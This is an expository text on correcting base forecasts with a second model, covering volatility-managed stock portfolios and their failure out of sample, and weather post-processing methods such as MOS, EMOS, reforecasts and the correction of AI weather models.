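*Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger, 2025) describes a test run at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The base model was Chronos, a neural network pretrained on many time series, which the researchers fine-tuned on share prices. It forecast the direction of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A second neural network, trained on Chronos's forecasts, predicted which were reliable. The researchers built this filter themselves, but they had no trading firm's strategy to defend.

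The filter raised the precision of upward forecasts from 55% to about 70%, but it lowered recall from 52% to about 7%. Recall here is measured against all actual rises, including those Chronos did not forecast. The system acted on only about 2% of downward forecasts.

Such a strict filter is hard to evaluate because it accepts so few forecasts. In a test with 250 forecasts and 150 actual rises, a recall of 7% and a precision of 70% would mean that the filter accepted about 15 forecasts, of which about 10 were correct. The standard error of the precision would be 12 percentage points if the forecasts were independent, and it is probably larger because week-ahead forecasts made on successive days overlap. Isufaj and colleagues also report no trading returns, so their results don't show whether the extra precision was worth the missed trades.

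Neither test rules out that meta-labelling works, but they show how much more data we would need to tell convincingly whether it does. That is one reason to look at a method that researchers have tested on decades of returns.

### Scaling a strategy by its volatility

Volatility management replaces the trained filter with a formula. If f is a strategy's return above the risk-free interest rate in month t, the managed return is:

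managed return = (c/v) × f

Here v is the variance of the strategy's daily returns in the previous month, and c is a constant that sets the average size of the position. If the position is normal after a month with a daily volatility of 1%, it falls to a quarter of normal after a month at 2% and rises to four times normal after a month at 0.5%.

Whether this helps depends on how returns change with risk. Suppose a strategy has equal numbers of calm months, with 3% volatility, and turbulent months, with 6%, and last month's volatility perfectly predicts this month's. If both kinds of month return 0.6% on average, the formula raises the Sharpe ratio by about a quarter, because it takes larger positions in the calm months, which return more per unit of risk. If average returns are instead proportional to variance, so that turbulent months return four times as much as calm ones, the formula lowers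 the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth.

Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, found that the US stock market resembled the first case. Volatile months tended to follow one another but did not bring much higher returns. Managing the market portfolio raised its Sharpe ratio by 25%. One dollar invested in 1926 grew to about $20,000 by 2015, compared with about $4,000 from simply holding the market.

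Moreira and Muir measured the benefit with a regression of the managed returns on the original ones:

managed return = α + β × f + error

The intercept, called alpha, is the average return the managed version earned beyond the return from holding β units of the original. For the market, alpha was 4.86% a year, with a standard error of 1.56. Alpha was also positive for most of the other well-known strategies they tested. They disclose that four asset managers paid for presentations of the research after it began to circulate.

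The formula leaves little room for overfitting. The constant c is calculated from the whole record, but it scales every return equally, so it does not affect the Sharpe ratio. Moreira and Muir emphasise that investors could easily apply the method in real time.

### The same formula on 103 strategies

*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to 103 US stock strategies, including nine that Moreira and Muir had used. In-sample, 77 of the managed versions had a positive alpha, which seems to support the original finding. The managed version had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original for 53 strategies and a lower one for 50. Eight of the differences were significantly positive and four were significantly negative.

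The two counts are compatible because a positive alpha is easier to achieve than a higher Sharpe ratio. Since c gives both versions the same volatility over the full record, β equals the correlation between them, which is usually well below 1. So the managed version has a positive alpha if its average return exceeds that correlation times the original's average return. For example, a strategy that buys shares that are cheap relative to their accounting value and bets against expensive ones returned 4.84% a year unmanaged and 4.64% managed, with a correlation of 0.57. Managing it lowered the return, but alpha was still 4.64 − 0.57 × 4.84 = 1.9%.

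Cederburg and colleagues also simulated what would happen if volatility persisted but had no relation to future returns. In these simulations, volatility management improved an average of 66 of the 103 Sharpe ratios. In the real data, it improved 53, which is significantly fewer and suggests that volatile months often did bring higher returns, as in the second of the two cases above.

### Hindsight in the mixing weight

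A positive alpha implies that some mixture of the managed and original versions would have had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original alone. For the market, the best mixture was 72% managed and 28% original, which raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.53.

An investor could have calculated the 72% only in 2016, at the end of the record. A rule of thumb would not have worked instead, because the best weight on the managed version ranged from −60% to 98% across the nine main strategies. The hindsight is easy to miss because the formula itself uses only past data.

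Cederburg and colleagues therefore ran a rolling-origin evaluation, starting with ten years of training data and re-estimating the weights every month. They let the combined strategy also hold cash and limited its position to five times the investor's capital. The benchmark followed the same procedure but excluded the managed version.

For the market portfolio, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.42. The benchmark is 0.46 here because the test leaves out the first ten years. The combination had a lower certainty equivalent return than the original in 72 of the 103 strategies. This measure is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the strategy, calculated in this test as the average return minus 2.5 times the variance.

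The result is less clear when measured by Sharpe ratio. The combination did worse in 58 cases and better in 45, a split that chance could easily produce. Only ten of the differences were significant, and eight of those favoured the combination. The evidence that the in-sample gains mostly disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that volatility management does harm.

Much of the market's in-sample gain came from the years around the Great Depression, at the start of the record. Investors who set their weights using data from that period would have relied heavily on the managed version, which did worse than the original after the first ten years.

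Cederburg and colleagues found similar instability in all 103 strategies. A statistical test detected at least one structural break in each strategy's regression, with an average of 2.4. They argue that these breaks explain the failure better than noise in the weights does, because starting with 20 or 30 years of training data instead of ten did not help much. They also compared the result with a more familiar use of alpha, adding a stock strategy to a market portfolio. There, 93 of 102 strategies had a positive alpha, and 75 still improved the Sharpe ratio in real time.

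Training only on recent data, the obvious response to a changing relationship, made the results worse as measured by certainty equivalent return. The combination was ahead in 17 cases instead of 31.

### Exceptions, and what they cost to trade

Three of the nine main strategies improved significantly, even in real time. The first, momentum, buys shares that have recently risen and bets against those that have fallen. The second, profitability, buys companies with a high return on equity and bets against those with a low one. The third, betting against beta, favours shares that move little with the market over those that move a lot.

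Some strategies will pass any test by luck, but the evidence for momentum is stronger. Earlier studies had already reported that management improved it, and in the wider sample management raised the Sharpe ratio of all nine versions of momentum, five of them significantly. The other two exceptions add less evidence than they seem to, because both are positively correlated with momentum.

Trading costs remove most of these gains. The formula changes positions every month, and momentum is already expensive to trade. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, repeated the real-time test for 1977 to 2020 and subtracted estimated trading costs. In the table, the first two columns of results come from Cederburg and colleagues and the last from DeMiguel and colleagues. Each cell gives the Sharpe ratio of the original strategy, then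 that of the managed version (first column) or the combination (second and third columns).

| Strategy | Full record, before costs | Real time, before costs | Real time, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.42, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.43 |
| Value (cheap shares) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.38 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Momentum | 0.48, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.92 | 0.11, 0.21 |
| Profitability | 0.74, 1.06 | 0.78, 1.13 | 0.31, 0.32 |
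| Betting against beta | 0.77, 1.01 | 0.79, 1.09 | 0.61, 0.75 |

After costs, the gain for momentum shrank from 0.43 to 0.10, and the gain for profitability fell almost to zero. None of the three improvements was significant at the 5% level.

Another proposed refinement was to manage volatility only when investors are optimistic. Barroso and Detzel found that the managed market portfolio beat the market only after years of high investor sentiment. In a draft of their paper, DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022) checked this with real-time weights. In the high-sentiment years, the combination raised the market's Sharpe ratio from 0.18 to 0.22 in-sample but lowered it to 0.08 out-of-sample, so the sentiment condition did not fix the meta-model's failure on new data.

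### Managing nine strategies together

DeMiguel and colleagues then tested a different design, which manages all nine strategies as one portfolio. The weight on strategy k is:

weight = aₖ + bₖ/s

Here s is the stock market's volatility in the previous month. A larger bₖ means the portfolio cuts strategy k more sharply when the market becomes volatile. Each strategy has its own bₖ, so the portfolio can cut momentum sharply and keep the size of another strategy almost constant. All 18 coefficients must be zero or positive, and they are chosen to give the best result after trading costs.

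From 1977 to 2020, with weights estimated only from earlier data, this portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.06 after costs, compared with 0.94 for the same portfolio without volatility management. The 13% gain was significant at the 1% level. The 2022 draft had reported a 16% gain.

A model with 18 coefficients succeeded where one with two had failed, partly because combining nine strategies averages out some of the error in individual weights. The ban on negative coefficients limits the damage from the remaining error, as it can in stacking. The portfolio also saves on trading costs, because when one strategy needs to buy a share and another needs to sell it, the two trades cancel. When DeMiguel and colleagues charged each strategy separately for its trades, management stopped helping in versions whose weights ignored trading costs.

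DeMiguel and colleagues attribute the failure of the single-strategy versions to estimation error, while Cederburg and colleagues attribute it to structural breaks. Another result at least partly supports the estimation-error explanation. DeMiguel and colleagues replaced the estimated weights with an equal split between the managed and original versions, and measured volatility over six months instead of one. The number of single strategies with a significant gain after costs, at the 10% level, rose from three to five out of nine. Equal weights may not explain the whole improvement, because the longer window also reduces trading. But the forecast combination puzzle would lead us to expect an improvement, because an equal split doesn't require estimating weights.

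The multifactor result is the strongest evidence in favour of volatility management, and it held up in several checks, including leaving out each strategy in turn and testing each half of the period separately. But only the coefficients were tested out of sample. By the time DeMiguel and colleagues designed the portfolio, earlier studies had used much of the same data to show which strategies benefited from management and how costs affected them. Later variations have the same limitation. Wang and Yan (2021), who had both worked on the study of 103 strategies, scaled returns by downside volatility, which counts only losses, but they tested the same nine strategies.

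Returns since 2020 provide a cleaner but weak test of the multifactor portfolio. The significance level that DeMiguel and colleagues report for 44 years of data implies that the gain of 0.12 in the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.05. Over six years, the standard error would be about 0.13, slightly larger than the gain.

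## Weather forecasts: a setting where second-stage corrections work

Weather services have corrected their forecasts with a second model for more than fifty years, and the gains usually carry over to new data. The base model is a physical model that divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The meta-model is a regression that relates the base model's output to what instruments later measured.

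Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined the method, known as model output statistics (MOS), in a 1972 paper. In January of that year, a MOS forecast of the chance of rain replaced one that forecasters at the US National Meteorological Center had made by judgement (Dallavalle, 2020). The regression can use recent observations and facts about the local geography and climate as well as the physical model's output (NOAA, *What is MOS?*).

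### Correcting the temperature at one station

Suppose a weather station stands on the floor of a narrow valley. On clear nights, cold air drains down the slopes and collects there. The physical model misses this because its grid cell averages the valley with the surrounding hills. Its forecast of the night's lowest temperature is 3 °C too warm on clear nights and right on average on overcast ones.

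If f is the forecast temperature and k is the forecast cloud cover, from 0 for a clear sky to 1 for an overcast one, this regression removes the error:

corrected forecast = −3 + f + 3k

A forecast of 8 °C becomes 5 °C on a clear night and 6.5 °C under half cloud cover, and stays at 8 °C on an overcast night. The forecaster estimates the three coefficients (−3, 1 and 3) by least squares from past nights.

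Suppose half of the nights are clear and half are overcast, and the unpredictable part of the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The raw forecast then has a mean squared error of 8.5. Subtracting the average error of 1.5 °C every night lowers this to 6.25, and the regression lowers it to 4.0, all of which comes from the unpredictable part.

Estimating three coefficients from 40 nights adds about 3 × 4/40 = 0.3 to the squared error, while the regression removes 4.5. Correcting a football forecaster's bias of eight percentage points took about 37 matches to remove as much error as it added. Here a few nights are enough, because the bias is as large as the random error around it.

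### Correcting the uncertainty as well

Since the early 1990s, weather services have run their models several times with slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but it is usually too narrow.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced a correction for both the forecast and its uncertainty. In its simplest form, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) forecasts a normal distribution with:

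mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The coefficients a and b correct the bias. The coefficients c and d, which cannot be negative, turn the ensemble's spread into a realistic range. If the spread is unrelated to the size of the error, d should be near zero.

For example, five runs might forecast 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 °C, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 2.5. If a is −1.5, b is 1, c is 3 and d is 0.8, the corrected forecast has a mean of 6.5 °C and a variance of 5. It gives a two-thirds chance that the temperature will be between 4.3 and 8.7 °C. The range of a good five-run ensemble should also contain the outcome two-thirds of the time, because the five forecasts divide the temperature scale into six equally likely intervals, and four of them lie within the range.

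Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest of North America. The five forecast runs started from different weather centres' data, so they gave each run its own coefficient. They refitted the coefficients for every forecast day, using the 40 most recent days with known outcomes. The test covered 39 days between April and June 2000.

The table compares EMOS with the raw ensemble and with an ensemble in which a regression corrected each run separately. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "below 5 °C" and "below 6 °C", and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

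| Forecast | Outcomes inside the two-thirds range | CRPS | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, raw ensemble | 53.9% | 1.61 | 2.73 |
| Pressure, each run corrected | 40.7% | 1.66 | 2.69 |
| Pressure, EMOS | 65.9% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| Temperature, raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.07 | 3.18 |
| Temperature, each run corrected | 31.1% | 1.89 | 2.95 |
| Temperature, EMOS | 68.6% | 1.61 | 2.91 |

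For temperature, correcting each run produced most of the gain in the central forecast. EMOS added little to that gain and mainly helped by giving the forecast range the right width.

Learned weights also did better than equal weights, since using equal weights made the scores up to 7% worse. Learned weights had not worked for forecasts of COVID-19 cases because the teams' relative accuracy changed too fast. In the weather forecasts, the pressure weights on the three most useful runs stayed clearly positive throughout the test, although some of the temperature weights drifted. As in stacking, similar runs produced negative weights, and forbidding these barely changed accuracy.

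Thirty-nine days is a short test, especially for pressure, which rises and falls across the whole region at once. EMOS's later success with other models, places and seasons is stronger evidence that it works.

### How much of the past to use

Gneiting and colleagues compared windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure. The errors fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, presumably because the older days came from a different season. They chose the 40-day window using the same 39 days on which they calculated the published scores, so those scores contain some selection bias. The bias is probably small, because the errors were almost the same for windows close to 40 days.

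Short windows make the coefficients noisy. In one 40-day window, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was only 0.11, and the coefficient d was practically zero. Over the full six months of data, the correlation was 0.33.

The noise is greater than it would be if each day's error were independent, because errors on successive days tend to be similar. If their correlation is ρ, n days carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts* (Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker, 2008) reports a correlation of about 0.2 for temperature forecasts a day or so ahead and 0.5 for those near ten days ahead. A 30-day window therefore carries about as much information as 20 independent days for the shorter forecasts and 10 for the longer ones.

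A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the forecaster corrects tomorrow's temperature by the average error of the last n days, the random error has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and successive errors have a correlation of 0.2. Suppose also that the bias changes steadily by 3 °C over six months, or 1/60 °C a day. The average error then describes the bias as it was (n + 1)/2 days ago. The correction adds the following amounts to the mean squared error:

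| Window | From noise | From the changing bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 20 days | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 35 days | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 60 days | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 90 days | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The best window is about 35 days, but any length from 20 to 60 days raises the error by at most 0.1, which is small compared with the unavoidable error of 4. *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012) also found that windows of 20 to 80 days all worked well in practice.

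Forecasts further ahead need longer windows. For a ten-day forecast, the newest usable training case is ten days old. If the random error is 4 °C and successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best window in this model is about 64 days. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that 30-day windows made wind corrections unstable for forecasts more than ten days ahead, so Kocsis and Baran used 60-day windows.

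Correcting rain forecasts takes much more data, because most days are dry and heavy rain is rare. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) used 720 days for its EMOS forecasts of rain, and *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) used 1,816, or about five years. Training periods this long mix all the seasons. Training only on days from the same time of year would avoid this, but in the 2019 study the loss of data outweighed the benefit.

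If a longer window is impractical, the forecaster can use a smaller meta-model. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) used a 40-day window and reduced the size of its neural network to avoid overfitting.

### When an upgrade makes the correction wrong

Weather services regularly improve their physical models, and an improvement can turn a good correction into a bad one. Suppose an upgrade reduces the error on clear nights in the valley from 3 °C to 1 °C. The old regression still subtracts 3 °C, so the corrected forecast is now 2 °C too cold, whereas the uncorrected forecast would be only 1 °C too warm.

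A 40-day window gradually replaces nights forecast by the old model with nights forecast by the new one. If clear nights are evenly spread, the correction does more harm than good for the first 20 days and is right again after 40. A regression fitted to five years of old forecasts would stay wrong until someone refitted it, and the new model would not yet have a long record of forecasts to use for that.

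One answer is to leave the physical model unchanged for years, but this delays improvements to it. *Ensemble Re-forecasting*, a conference paper by Hamill, Whitaker and Wei, reports that the US National Weather Service had come to rely less on MOS for this reason. Decision-makers at many weather centres believed forecasts would improve faster if the physical models could be updated freely.

### Rerunning the model on the past

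To produce reforecasts, the weather service runs one version of the physical model on past dates, starting each run from that day's weather conditions. The forecaster can then compare decades of forecasts from a single model with the weather that followed.

In *Ensemble reforecasting*, Hamill, Whitaker and Wei (2004) corrected forecasts from a 1998 version of the main US global weather model. They ran the model 15 times for every day from 1979 to 2001. They then used a logistic regression with one input, usually the mean of the 15 forecasts, to estimate the probability that a period of several days would be unusually warm, cold, wet or dry.

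The conference paper's comparison with the official forecasts used a regression trained on data from before 2000 and tested on 100 days in the winters of 2001 and 2002, at 153 stations. The corrected forecasts for days 8 to 14 were better than the official forecasts for days 6 to 10, which human forecasters had based on newer, more detailed models. The 100 days contain only about 14 separate weeks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The National Weather Service nevertheless planned to use the method as a starting point for its own second-week forecasts, according to NOAA's *Improving Week 2 Weather Forecasts Through "Re-Forecasting"*.

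About ten years of training data gave nearly all of the benefit. When computing time limited the number of reforecasts, it was better to skip days and cover more years, because successive days are so similar.

Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006), in *Reforecasts*, showed why a single year of data can mislead. For each year from 1979 to 2001, they estimated the model's temperature bias about 1.5 km above a point near Kansas City. At most times of year and for most forecast lengths, the estimates varied from year to year by more than the bias itself.

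They also corrected rain forecasts by finding up to 75 past forecasts that resembled the current one and using the rain that fell on those dates. This made the old model, with grid points about 200 km apart, much more skilful than the newer, more detailed operational ensemble. For light rain of at least 2.5 mm a day, 24 years of reforecasts were little better than three. For heavy rain of at least 25 mm, the longer record clearly helped, because three years contain few similar storms.

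Reforecasts take a lot of computing time, but a simplified model needs less. By the same paper's estimate, a version with half the detail and half as many runs would use 1/32 as much computing time as the main forecast, so sixteen years of reforecasts would take as much as six months of normal operation.

These gains might have come from the weakness of the 1998 US model, so Hagedorn and colleagues tested a 2005 model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose ensemble was then the best in the world. They used weekly reforecasts from 20 autumns and fitted a separate EMOS correction to each of 439 North American stations, leaving out the year they were forecasting. The corrected temperature forecast for four to five days ahead was as good as the raw forecast for one day ahead. The 1998 US model, once corrected, also beat the uncorrected ECMWF model.

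They then forecast the autumn of 2005, which came after the period the reforecasts covered. For the first few days ahead, training on the previous 30 days worked about as well as training on 20 years. At longer ranges, training on 20 years worked better. The reforecasts came from the same model, but Hagedorn and colleagues point out that they used an older method to estimate each day's starting conditions, which may have made their biases slightly different from those of the 2005 forecasts.

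### Borrowing data from other stations

A forecaster who cannot wait for more days of data can pool several stations and fit one correction to all of them. Gneiting and colleagues did this with about 157 pressure readings a day. At that rate, a 40-day window provides nearly 6,300 cases for fitting eight coefficients, so the optimism should be negligible.

But neighbouring stations share the same weather. If a storm arrives six hours late, the forecast is wrong at all of them. By the same adjustment as for football games played in the same week, m stations whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth this many independent ones:

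m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between them, 157 stations count as only about 3.3 independent stations. Doubling the number of stations barely changes this figure, because it can't exceed 1/ρ. Forty days of readings are therefore equivalent to about 130 independent cases, or fewer once the similarity between successive days is counted.

Pooling data from different places also hides local biases. In the 2006 rain study, the model usually forecast too little rain near Mount Shasta in California. It usually forecast too much in Medford, Oregon, because its smoothed terrain left out the mountains that shelter the town. These opposite errors would partly cancel out in a single correction fitted to both places.

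Separate corrections therefore tend to do better when the window is long enough. *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (2021) tested windows of 20 to 60 days and found that fitting each station separately worked better than one pooled fit when the window was longer. Kocsis and Baran fitted EMOS, which has four coefficients, to each station alone. For a more flexible method, they sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and fitted one correction to each group.

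Treating stations as independent would also make a test look too conclusive. Kocsis and Baran had 9,246 stations but only 79 test days. To calculate error bars, they averaged each day's scores over all stations, then resampled blocks of consecutive days.

### Correcting AI weather models

Some of the newest base models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. They too have systematic errors, partly because their grids are coarse. ECMWF runs an AI ensemble alongside its physical one, and *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes that both often need statistical correction. Few studies have tested how well such correction works on AI models, according to *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026).

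In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) took the correction system that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology already used for physical models and applied it, unchanged, to ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. The system learned from the previous 30 days. They tested it at 569 stations over about 16 weeks, from April to July 2024, on temperature, humidity (measured by dew point) and wind.

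The correction improved the AI forecasts about as much as the physical ones. In some cases it added more than a day of skill, so a corrected four-day forecast, for example, was as accurate as an uncorrected three-day one. Nobody had tuned the system for the AI model, so such tuning cannot explain the gain.

Trotta and colleagues also combined the AI model with two physical forecasts. The best weights jumped from hour to hour, partly because of noise, so the team smoothed the weights. The combination was more accurate than a combination without the AI model, even where the AI model was less accurate than the physical forecasts. This part of the test was less strict about time order, because the team fitted weights on each half of the period and applied them to the other half. The forecasts for the earlier half therefore used weights fitted to later data.

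Kocsis and Baran compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's two ensembles up to 15 days ahead. They trained the corrections on the previous 60 days and tested them on forecasts for September to November 2025. Both raw ensembles did worse than a simple benchmark made from each station's 50 most recent observations. After correction, both beat the benchmark significantly up to 11 days ahead.

The EMOS correction also removed most of the difference between the AI and physical ensembles. Before it, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse at every forecast range. Afterward, the physical ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. This suggests that much of its original lead came from errors that a simple formula could remove.

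EMOS had a better CRPS than the more flexible method for the first week, although the flexible method's ranges contained the outcome at a rate closer to the intended one. Even with only four coefficients, the fit sometimes produced absurd values when a station's window included an extremely strong wind, so Kocsis and Baran had to penalise large coefficients.

The test covered only one variable in one autumn. ECMWF replaced both models with upgraded versions on 12 May 2026, so coefficients fitted to the 2025 forecasts may no longer suit either one.

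### Why these corrections last

Many weather forecast errors have lasting physical causes. Hagedorn and colleagues found that subtracting the average error gave 60% to 80% of the total improvement in the European forecasts. The improvements were largest where the raw forecasts were worst, often in the mountains of western North America, where the model's terrain differs most from the real terrain. Terrain doesn't change between seasons the way a football team's coaching can, so a correction based on past errors is more likely to work on new forecasts.

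Checking forecasts daily gives a weather station 365 results a year, compared with 17 regular-season games for an NFL team. Even if successive forecast errors have a correlation of 0.2, those 365 results are worth about 240 independent ones. If the bias changes, a weather forecaster can notice within weeks and refit the correction.

Third, the base model can be rerun. A weather service can use today's physical model to produce the forecasts it would have made in 1985, which is impossible with today's crowd of forecasters. AI models should make these reforecasts much faster and less energy-intensive, since ECMWF's runs ten times as fast as the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. However, AI models are trained on archives of past weather, so a reforecast for a date in the archive is an in-sample prediction, which could contaminate the correction. To avoid this, the forecaster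 would have to use dates after the AI model's training period or make out-of-fold reforecasts.
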